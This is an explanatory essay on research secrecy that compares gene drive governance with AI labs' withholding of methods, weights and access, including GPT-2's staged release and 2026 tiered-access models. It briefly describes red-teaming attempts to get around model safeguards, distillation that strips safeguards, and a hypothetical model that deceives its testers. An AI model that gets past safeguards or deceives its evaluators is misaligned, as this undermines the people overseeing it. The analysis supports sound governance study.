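The Convention has 196 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026), but the United States is not one of them. It therefore cannot block decisions and has no duties under the treaty. Its absence did not help the campaigners in 2016, because four other countries objected. A moratorium on development would also not have formally bound the American laboratories that had built the first CRISPR drives in yeast and fruit flies. If other countries had stopped and the United States had not, the work might have become more concentrated there.

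To try to get around this, the decisions address "other Governments" as well as members. But even for members, the decisions only make requests, using verbs such as "urges", "invites" and "calls upon", and those on gene drives set no penalty for ignoring them. Their practical effect depends on national regulators choosing to follow them, or on opponents being able to embarrass a government that did not.

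### Nobody proposed limiting publication

The campaigners wanted to control research and environmental release. A halt to development would have left scientists with less to publish, but the campaigners did not ask them in the 2016 call to withhold anything they already knew, and the draft paragraph from Cancún contained no such request. In 2014, David Gurwitz had proposed keeping technical details confidential, but neither the campaigners nor the governments took up the idea.

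Governments asked for more openness. In the 2016 decision, they invited evidence about benefits and harms and told the Convention's secretariat to put it online. The 2018 decision called on governments and organisations to keep sharing their assessments, including those of gene drives. The 2026 draft made knowledge-sharing one of three main aims and listed UNESCO's recommendation on open science among its references.

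Campaigners came closest to asking for limits on information in a separate dispute about genetic sequences. They objected that companies could use sequences published online without the agreement of the countries or communities the genes came from, and without benefiting them. They were worried about unfair use, and did not argue that the sequences were too dangerous to publish.

Openness also suited the campaigners, because people need to know a project exists to object to it, and a community needs to know its design to give informed consent. The campaigns are therefore a precedent for trying to pause research or use, but not for withholding papers.

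### Burkina Faso and the question of who decides

National governments can impose restrictions that the Convention has not. According to Truthdig, Peru extended a national moratorium on genetically modified organisms in 2021, and Mexico banned growing modified maize. For gene drives, the most important national decision so far came from Burkina Faso, where Target Malaria had spent years preparing to test its mosquitoes in stages.

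In August 2025, the national authorities there ordered Target Malaria to suspend its activities after it had released a small number of modified mosquitoes. The mosquitoes were designed to produce mostly male offspring and had no gene drive. Think Global Health reported that the project already had biosafety, environmental and local community approvals. The 2018 decision asks for roughly the same approvals before a gene drive is released, but having them did not prevent the suspension.

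The suspension achieved more in one country than the campaigners had achieved in nine years of international talks. It is poor evidence of how governments will judge gene drives, because the mosquitoes in the suspended project could not spread a trait through a gene drive. But it suggests that a government may not distinguish between a preparatory release and the later release of a gene drive. Target Malaria's staged approach relies on that distinction, since the early stages are meant to build experience and trust with less risky insects.

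Target Malaria still works with regulators and communities in Uganda, using mosquitoes without gene drives, and plans no environmental releases there. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* suggested that the African public, and not only scientists, might have the final say. But *On the question of gene drives, "Africa will have the ultimate say"* asked whether people in Uganda knew they were being consulted. In November 2026, *Malaria control* still treated the question of who controls the risks, rules and use of gene drives in Africa as open.

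"Africa" could mean several different decision-makers. A village might agree to a release that its national government forbids, as events in Burkina Faso showed. Governments also disagree with one another, as they did in Nairobi, where South Africa and Tanzania wanted a new expert group and Zimbabwe opposed it. If one country approves a self-spreading mosquito, it may in effect decide for its neighbours too, because mosquitoes are harder to expel than a project.

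The CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), a position paper from a network of campaign groups, called for governments to discuss gene drives and obtain consent to them "at global level". This would protect every country that a drive might reach, but it would also let countries with no malaria block a malaria drive intended mainly for Africa. The narrower rule that governments dropped in Cancún required consent only from countries whose wildlife a drive might affect. Under that rule, most of the countries with a veto over a malaria drive would have malaria themselves.

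Even that rule could stop most releases. If a drive might spread to five neighbouring countries, and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. Supporters of the rule could reply that a release should not go ahead unless all five governments, which face the same disease, agree to it. Opponents could object that a single refusal would mean more deaths from malaria in the country that wanted the release.

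## What has the AI field withheld, and for what reasons?

AI developers have withheld methods, training data, model weights, and access to models. They have publicly cited safety mostly when restricting weights or access. The leading laboratories also keep most of their methods and data secret, but the known reasons are mainly commercial. The field therefore has several precedents for restricting dangerous models but very few for restricting dangerous methods.

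| What a developer can withhold | What an outsider could do with it | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Train a similar model, given enough data and hardware | No |
| The training data | Train other models on it, or check what the model learned from | No |
| The weights | Run, copy and retrain the model without permission | No |
| Access to the model | Use it through the developer's service, subject to any safeguards | Yes |

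When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it published a paper on the method but withheld the full model's weights. Some companies now release their models' weights but disclose little other information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which let anyone download their flagship models, averaged 30 out of 100.

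### The first proposals and GPT-2

AI researchers have traditionally published almost everything. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues, a group of 26 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, asked whether that should change. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, they suggested that some findings, such as those on computer security, might need a risk assessment before publication. They called this the norm in biotechnology, which was somewhat overstated, given how late the bird flu review had come.

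They posed the idea as a question and wondered whether it was premature. They also raised two alternatives. Researchers could share sensitive results only with organisations that met certain security and ethical standards, or a company could let customers use a model through a central service without seeing how it worked. Central services have since become the usual way to sell AI, and eight of the 13 flagship models that Wan and colleagues examined were available only this way.

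Brundage and colleagues noted that AI researchers who did withhold results usually wanted to protect intellectual property. They warned companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served "corporate competitiveness", and wanted anyone who restricted publication to state their reasons publicly.

Three of these authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, also wrote *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and phishing messages. It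 knew other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI didn't try to withhold the method. It wrote that the innovations behind it were so central to the field that nobody could control them without "slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". It described GPT-2 as a direct enlargement of its earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters, or weights, and more than ten times the data. Any specialist could learn much of the method from that sentence. Bostrom distinguished hazardous ideas from hazardous data, and the method was a hazardous idea that redaction would have done little to contain.

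OpenAI then published larger versions of the model in May and August, and the full version on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that this "staged release" left time between versions to study risks and benefits, which outside partners did. One partner, a team at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full one. Another partner, a terrorism research centre, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone.

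When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean the delay helped, GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals, or nobody had noticed the misuse. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size copy, and some developers of similar models had chosen to release their own in stages. By November others had published larger models, so OpenAI no longer had much to protect. It said it finished the staged release anyway to give the field a complete test case. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence".

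### The quarrel over GPT-2

The digital rights group EFF did not settle whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but thought OpenAI had handled the decision badly. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before independent researchers could study it, and published a list of general dangers instead of a proper risk assessment. EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker can fix it. No single company could fix people's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model.

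Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, objected to the decision itself in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished "destructive" technologies, such as engineered viruses, from "deceptive" ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to the first kind, but that the best defence against the second is for everyone to know about it. In his view, people stopped trusting photographs once they had heard of Photoshop, and would learn to distrust text in the same way.

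The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been easier to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's distinction has held up better than his conclusion, because the AI companies' main worries in 2026 are hacking and biology, and knowing that cyberattacks exist does not make anyone immune to them. By his own reasoning, the case for restricting models that could help with either is much stronger than the case for restricting GPT-2.

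Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya tried to make the argument more precise. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how serious misuse would be, whether restriction would prevent it, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. Someone who thought GPT-2 harmless might therefore still support withholding it, as practice for a later model. They listed five questions that the field had to answer:

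- What options exist for releasing research?
- In which circumstances should researchers use each option?
- What process should govern the choice?
- Who should take part in it?
- Who should manage and pay for all this?

AI companies have developed many answers to the question of what to publish, when, and to whom, including staged publication, central services and access for approved users. They have made less progress on who should take part in the decision, because the developer still usually makes it itself.

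### What laboratories publish about their methods

The 2025 transparency index gives the best overall picture of what AI companies currently withhold. Of its 100 items, 34 concern how a company built its model, including the data, computing power, training stages and cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each disclosed at most three of these, and Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none. Companies were more willing to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

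These scores are only a rough measure of secrecy about methods relevant to capabilities. Just three of the 34 items are specifically about training methods and code, while others cover carbon emissions or how the company pays the people who produce its data. The average score for all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in transparency because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the items, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the rest stricter.

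The leading companies do not seem to have become more open since. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic launched two models in June 2026 without disclosing their size, architecture, training data or training methods.

Younger companies often publish no research papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study in which the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team looked for papers led by staff at 317 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion each. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of all the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work, so it is better evidence that companies are retreating from scientific journals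 than that they are becoming less open.

Researchers quoted in the same report gave a commercial reason for withholding research. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it because a patent protects the drug, whereas an AI company usually gains little by describing a technical advance. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Google patented some aspects, but rivals built businesses on the idea without paying for it.

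Google DeepMind has since become more careful about what it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that one current researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer papers now. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company had also held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

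The policy may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep staff. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind began losing more researchers to rivals around the time it tightened its rules, and that analysts at Zeki, which studies the movement of AI talent, saw a possible connection. But the most popular destination was Anthropic, which hired 25% of those who left over the previous 12 months. Anthropic discloses little about how it builds its models, so researchers probably didn't leave mainly to publish freely.

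The policies that companies have published are short and general. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. In a 2019 statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google said it would review research for "potential risks for abuse" before making it available. It would weigh the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the danger. Neither policy specifies what kind of method the company would keep secret. DeepMind's more specific rule became public only because its staff described it to a newspaper, and they said the concern was competition.

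### Partial restrictions in 2026

Anthropic restricts access by selling the same underlying model in two versions. It introduced the arrangement in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which it initially offered to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Separate AI systems screen requests to Fable. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos users and planned to lift the biology ones for selected researchers.

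Anthropic acknowledged that Fable's safeguards also caught harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry. It estimated that the safeguards affected less than 5% of sessions. External testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around them and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually, and aimed to make attempts slow and expensive enough that it would notice them.

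Anthropic continued the arrangement on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is available to all users, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. This is close to the selective sharing that the American government could not organise for bird flu. It is easier for Anthropic because approved users never receive a copy of the model. A flu laboratory that had read the missing methods would have kept that knowledge, whereas Anthropic can close a customer's account. It has already suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch, and later restored it. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the interruption to government directives.

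The Chinese company Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't control access after publication. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Presumably much of the ability to hack comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot didn't want to remove.

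The protection may also be temporary. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and anyone with the right skills and hardware can now train the model further on what the company left out. Models trained without virus data have the same weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed controlling new data as a remedy, but this would achieve less against cyberattacks because a great deal of writing about them is already public.

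In these cases, Anthropic limited what people could do with a finished model and Moonshot limited what its model learned, but neither company restricted a method. A rival that knew how either company trained its models could build one without those limits.

### Telling safety from commerce

Whether a restriction hurts a company's business is evidence of its motives, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Anthropic's safeguards irritate paying customers and sometimes lead to worse answers. Anthropic also charges the same price for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so it does not appear to be using the restriction to sell a premium product. Moonshot accepted a lower score in a market where companies advertise their scores. Safety is a believable reason in both cases. By contrast, a company would have a commercial reason to hide a valuable training method from its rivals even if the method were harmless.

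Even when withholding a model sets its developer back, that does not prove the developer's safety concerns are sincere, because calling a model too dangerous to publish also advertises how powerful it is. Zachary Lipton, a critic of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, suggested that the decision might be a disingenuous way of creating hype.

Another clue to companies' motives is whether the information they withhold is dangerous. A company worried about misuse would mainly hide what helps attackers. Yet many companies in the transparency index also didn't disclose how much water they used for training, which wouldn't help a criminal but might help a competitor estimate how much computing power went into the model. DeepMind also has no obvious safety reason to hold back results that make Google's models look weak. It might have one for holding back a paper on flaws in OpenAI's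 models, if attackers could exploit the flaws before OpenAI fixed them.

How a restriction ends can also indicate its purpose. The laboratory that withheld the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin was waiting for a treatment. OpenAI studied the effects of each version of GPT-2 before publishing the next. But a six-month embargo expires whether or not anyone has prepared a defence, so it makes more sense as a way to stay six months ahead of competitors.

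These clues don't help when a company would make the same choice for safety as for profit. Fable 5 also has a safeguard against "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that competitors in authoritarian countries have tried this on a large scale, and could produce models that are almost as capable but lack the safeguards. That is a reasonable fear, but Anthropic would want to stop competitors from copying its product anyway.

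The motive for secrecy matters, even though it does not change how much a secret method could help an attacker. A company that keeps a method secret for profit may publish it once the commercial advantage has gone, even if the method is still dangerous. It may also hide things that would make everyone safer, such as a better way to prevent misuse.

The most reliable check would be an independent reviewer who could see the withheld material and report whether the danger justified the secrecy. Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, but the terms are in dispute. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for strict control over what evaluators could make public, because they feared for their trade secrets. Both had recently promised evaluators independence. Anthropic replied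 that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it removed secret details but did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Disclosing large cuts is useful because it tells readers that something is missing, though they still can't judge whether the missing material was dangerous or only commercially valuable.

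### The case for openness

Openness lets people check what companies claim. Ioannidis asked how anyone could otherwise know that the claims were true and reproducible. He was among the first to point out that the blood-testing company Theranos, later exposed as a fraud, had published no peer-reviewed research. Outsiders have similar reasons to be cautious about AI companies. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from questions that were in the training data.

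This is a good argument for publishing evaluations and letting outsiders test models, but a weaker one for publishing every training method. An independent tester can measure how well a model hacks without knowing how its developer trained it. A reviewer sworn to confidentiality could check the training data for overlap with the tests. The public would have to trust that reviewer, which is harder if the company chose the reviewer and can edit the report.

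Researchers also need access to models to make them safer. For this reason, EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics the full GPT-2 model, and OpenAI partly did so. By August 2019 it had agreements with four research institutions, which studied misuse, bias and detection while the full model was still unpublished. This shows that selective sharing can work on a small scale. But OpenAI chose the partners, and a critic it had not chosen would have had to wait or build a similar model. Zhang added that open code lets researchers build on each other's work quickly instead of repeating it. When that work is a method for making AI more capable, the benefit is hard to separate from the danger, because sharing the method also helps people build dangerous systems more quickly.

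The loss to other sciences is harder to assess. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind, under its new rules, would be unlikely to share another project like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used it. But the reported embargo applied to generative AI and might not have covered AlphaFold.

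The hardest objection to answer is that secrecy concentrates power. EFF feared that if OpenAI made secrecy respectable, AI research would come to resemble an arms race between large companies. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that less openness could give "a few wealthy research groups and nations" disproportionate control. They thought fair procedures for deciding what to withhold could reduce this danger, but a company that withheld a method under those procedures would still have it.

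A rule against publishing a method would still let its inventor use it. A gene drive gives its inventors no power over anyone else until they release it into the wild, and an authority can refuse permission for that. An AI company can immediately use a secret training method to build models, which it may use itself for months before it sells them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that staff at both companies were worried about models the public had not seen. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that laboratories have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. If they are right, withholding a method from the public protects people from others who might use it, but not from the company that invented it.

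## Would withholding an AI method keep it from others?

Withholding an AI method would probably keep it from rival laboratories for some months, and for longer from people who lack their skills and computing power. How much a few months matter depends on what defenders can do in that time. Most of what made openness reasonable for gene drives is weaker or missing in AI, so the reasoning that led Kevin Esvelt to publish may favour restraint here. However, AI models are making it easier for outsiders to use a method, and perhaps to discover it independently.

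### How publication helps attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for deciding whether publishing a piece of research will increase or reduce misuse. Publication can help both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask which group it helps more.

On the attackers' side, they first ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If so, publication adds little. They then ask whether attackers could use the knowledge, which depends on whether attackers notice and understand the paper and how much of what they need is in it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

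Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a method. If five could work it out themselves and 30, including those five, could use a published version, publication would let 25 more groups use it. The remaining 70 couldn't use it even if it were published.

The size of this zone depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and a trained model's weights help those that couldn't afford the training. A company can describe a method but withhold the code, which would mainly slow less skilled groups. However, Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without code often prompts others to write it.

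The same two questions apply to defenders. It also matters how many people would start working on a solution if they knew about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can fix it for all its users at once, whereas a fault in a common type of door lock stays dangerous until thousands of owners have replaced their locks. Publication can also alert defenders to a danger, but this helps little if the danger was already obvious.

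Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" By that rule, Esvelt should have asked in 2014 whether every laboratory with CRISPR expertise ought to keep quiet about gene drives, not only whether one of them was likely to publish. The rule makes sense for a field that can agree on a policy, but a laboratory that can't persuade its rivals to keep quiet still has to consider what they will do, because its own silence may achieve nothing.

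The framework covers deliberate misuse and only briefly discusses accidents, which Esvelt considered the greater danger from gene drives. It also leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. So there might still be good reasons to publish a method even if doing so would help attackers more than defenders.

### Borrowing rules from another field

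Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers had taken their ideas about publication from computer security, as OpenAI did when it described its handling of GPT-2 as "responsible disclosure". Publishing software flaws after a delay works well because the software's maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. OpenAI's critics borrowed from computer security too. One of two master's students at Brown University who had replicated GPT-2 pointed out that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, which had published a similar model, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse, as in information security.

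In 2003 a computer security researcher applied the same habits to locks and published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems one building at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People can't easily stop recognising one another by voice, and software to detect fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it "in a significant fraction of cases", and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

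They wrote this when the main fear was AI that imitates people. By 2026 companies were also worried about hacking. Publication seems safer when software flaws can be repaired over the internet, but defenders now have less time to install the repairs, so rules that suited computer security in 2019 may no longer suit even that field. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* that an open-weight model could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that October and cites a report that emergency responders were struggling to cope.

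The warning applies equally to anyone who wants to borrow a rule from gene drive governance. Biologists had reasons for openness that depended on how insects breed and how laboratories work, so anyone comparing the two fields has to consider each reason separately.

### Gene drives and AI methods compared

The table applies the framework's factors to a published gene drive design and to a published method for training more capable AI models.

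| Factor | Gene drive design | AI training method |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able to find it themselves | Many laboratories that use CRISPR | Few for methods that need costly experiments, many for cheap ones |
| Skill and equipment needed to use it | A laboratory, breeding facilities and experience with the species | Engineers, data and computing hardware, at widely varying cost |
| Speed of harm | Usually years, because it spreads by breeding | Months to train a model, then possibly hours |
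| Visibility | Clear to anyone who sequences the right species | Often invisible outside the group using it |
| Existence of a fix | A second drive might overwrite the first | None for the method itself, only for some of its uses |
| Speed at which a fix spreads | Generations | From hours for some software to years for habits and old equipment |
| Reversibility | Partial, and ecological damage may last | Nobody can recall the method or downloaded weights |
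| Cost of copying | High in the laboratory, then free in the wild | Close to zero |

The strongest point in favour of secrecy in AI is that few groups may be able to find a given method. Many laboratories could have thought of a CRISPR drive in 2014, but Ho (2026) points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that many of the most notable advances in language models came from OpenAI and Google, which have some of the largest computing budgets. Most of the computing power that AI laboratories buy goes into experiments, including tests of whether an idea still works at large scale. If only a handful of companies can afford to find a method, keeping it secret could achieve more than hiding a gene drive design would have. Secrecy would achieve less for a cheap technique that gets more out of a finished model, since thousands of programmers might come across it.

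Skill and equipment are barriers in both fields. Training one of the largest AI models is so expensive that, for a time, hardware may exclude more people than the difficulty of building a gene drive does. But once one group has paid for the training and published the weights, everyone else can benefit from the method without understanding it. The nearest equivalent for gene drives is releasing one into the environment, which a regulator can forbid.

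A published AI method does no harm until somebody trains a model with it, so defenders get a warning they would not have if a company published the weights. Once the model exists, though, one person can use it against targets in many countries on the same day.

Misuse of an AI method may also be harder to notice than a gene drive. Outsiders may never learn that a group is running a model on its own computers, and the model's output can be hard to recognise. Grover's developers found that after their detector removed the articles it recognised from the output of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

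A gene drive is arguably worse than software only in that it copies itself in the wild whether or not anyone wants it to. An AI model usually spreads because people choose to download it, but they can do that in minutes, while a drive takes months or years to spread through an insect population.

The two fields differ most in how a harmful release could be countered. A second gene drive might overwrite the first, as one has in yeast, but no later AI method can remove people's knowledge of an earlier one. Defenders have to protect everything a more capable model might attack, such as software, banks or suppliers of synthetic DNA. The new method may help them, since a model that is better at finding flaws also helps people repair them, but an attacker still needs only one unrepaired flaw.

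### Whether the reasons for openness carry over

Esvelt was willing to publish because he thought gene drives were slow, obvious and easily countered. A powerful AI training method is slow only until someone has trained a model, its use is often not obvious, and only some kinds of misuse are easy to counter. An AI researcher who applied the same test would have less reason to publish and might have good reason not to.

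His argument about accidents applies better to AI, though it supports publishing only a warning, not the method. It was hard to warn biologists about accidental gene drives without giving away the idea. An AI company can often warn of a danger, such as a new kind of model that deceives its testers, without explaining how to train one. Even a warning has a drawback, because news that something is possible encourages others to try it.

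Another of his reasons was that the idea would not have stayed secret for long. This may also be true of AI methods. If so, withholding one would be justified in principle but would delay others only briefly.

### How quickly methods spread

Known cases suggest that rivals can reconstruct a major advance within months, often from little more than the news that it worked. Ho writes that methods spread when researchers gossip, change employers, or work backwards from what a company has made public. Ho also suggests there may be "four minute mile" effects, in which a breakthrough persuades other laboratories that the goal is reachable and worth more effort.

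DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 is the best-documented example. At first, outsiders knew only the general outline of its design. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold, a rival that scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the academics' paper. Partial secrecy had not kept the general approach from the academics, but the details they lacked may account for some of the gap in accuracy.

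Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, spread at a similar pace. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power for training. Ho had heard that Anthropic built one within about two weeks of the announcement, though this is hearsay. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the method may have stayed secret for longer than the public dates suggest.

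The replication of GPT-2 shows that a determined newcomer may not need a large company's resources. Two students at Brown had published their own version by October 2019, eight months after OpenAI announced the model. But OpenAI had described the method openly, so the students had to overcome the cost of training, not a lack of knowledge.

These examples are a biased sample. People learn about a secret method when somebody else rediscovers it or its owner reveals it, so a training technique that one company has kept secret for three years would not appear on anyone's list. The examples also concern famous results, which attract the most effort from rivals. A modest improvement that a company never announced could stay secret much longer, because nobody would know to look for it.

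Ho offers indirect evidence that secrecy still has some effect. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which would be strange if they could just learn the leading companies' results. Some of those experiments presumably test their own ideas, so the computing power used for experiments doesn't measure how much they are missing of what the leading companies know.

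### What the gap between open and closed models measures

Direct evidence is scarce, so people often look at the gap between the best open-weight and closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them on an index of general ability, counting the days between each open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

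In cybersecurity the gap seems to be wider. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, matched the best open-weight model of October to closed models from half a year before. But the figures depend heavily on the test:

- Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months in general ability between January and late May.
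- AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. In earlier models it had measured gaps of six to ten months.
- CAISI, the American government's testing centre, matched the same model to a closed one from December 2025 in general ability and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so by this test it was further behind in general ability than in hacking.
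- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of eight to ten months when the questions were private and four to six when they were public. Developers may be tuning their models to the public ones.

None of these figures measures how long a method takes to leak, because the gap can last longer than the secret. A company may know exactly how a rival trained its model but lack the chips to do the same. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a company with enough chips would have to finish a training run after learning a new method, and that takes three months in Ho's example.

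It can also be shorter. Distillation transfers some of a better model's ability without revealing how the original developer produced it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Companies can also reach the same score by different methods. If Moonshot's final training run took three months, it began before Fable 5.1 went on sale, so the 64 days can't be the time Moonshot needed to learn from that release.

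Public release dates can also understate the lead of closed companies, which, as Raschka notes, may have had equally good private models long before their public ones. Some companies that know a method may also keep their best weights private, as Alibaba does, and a gap measured by open-weight releases leaves them out.

The leading closed companies already keep most of their methods secret, yet open-weight models are only about three months behind the publicly available closed models in general ability. If those companies published everything, their open-weight rivals would probably still not overtake them, because the rivals have less computing power. So today's secrecy about methods probably adds no more than those three months to the public lead, and perhaps much less. Stricter secrecy might add more, particularly if companies also stopped others from training on their models' answers.

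### What defenders can do with the time

Two discoveries in cryptography in 2026 illustrate how the right decision about publishing depends on how soon defenders can fix the problem. Both were flaws found by AI models, not methods for training AI. Anthropic published one flaw when defenders could act at once, and a little over four months later kept quiet about another that they could not address right away.

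The first concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a mathematical procedure for checking that a message or website is genuine). According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a team that included researchers at the university and the Dutch research centre CWI designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, and had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The new attack could break the smallest version of HAWK in about 2³⁸ steps, 67 million times fewer than the 2⁶⁴ or so needed by earlier estimates. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but users would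 have needed keys twice as long for the security they had expected, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

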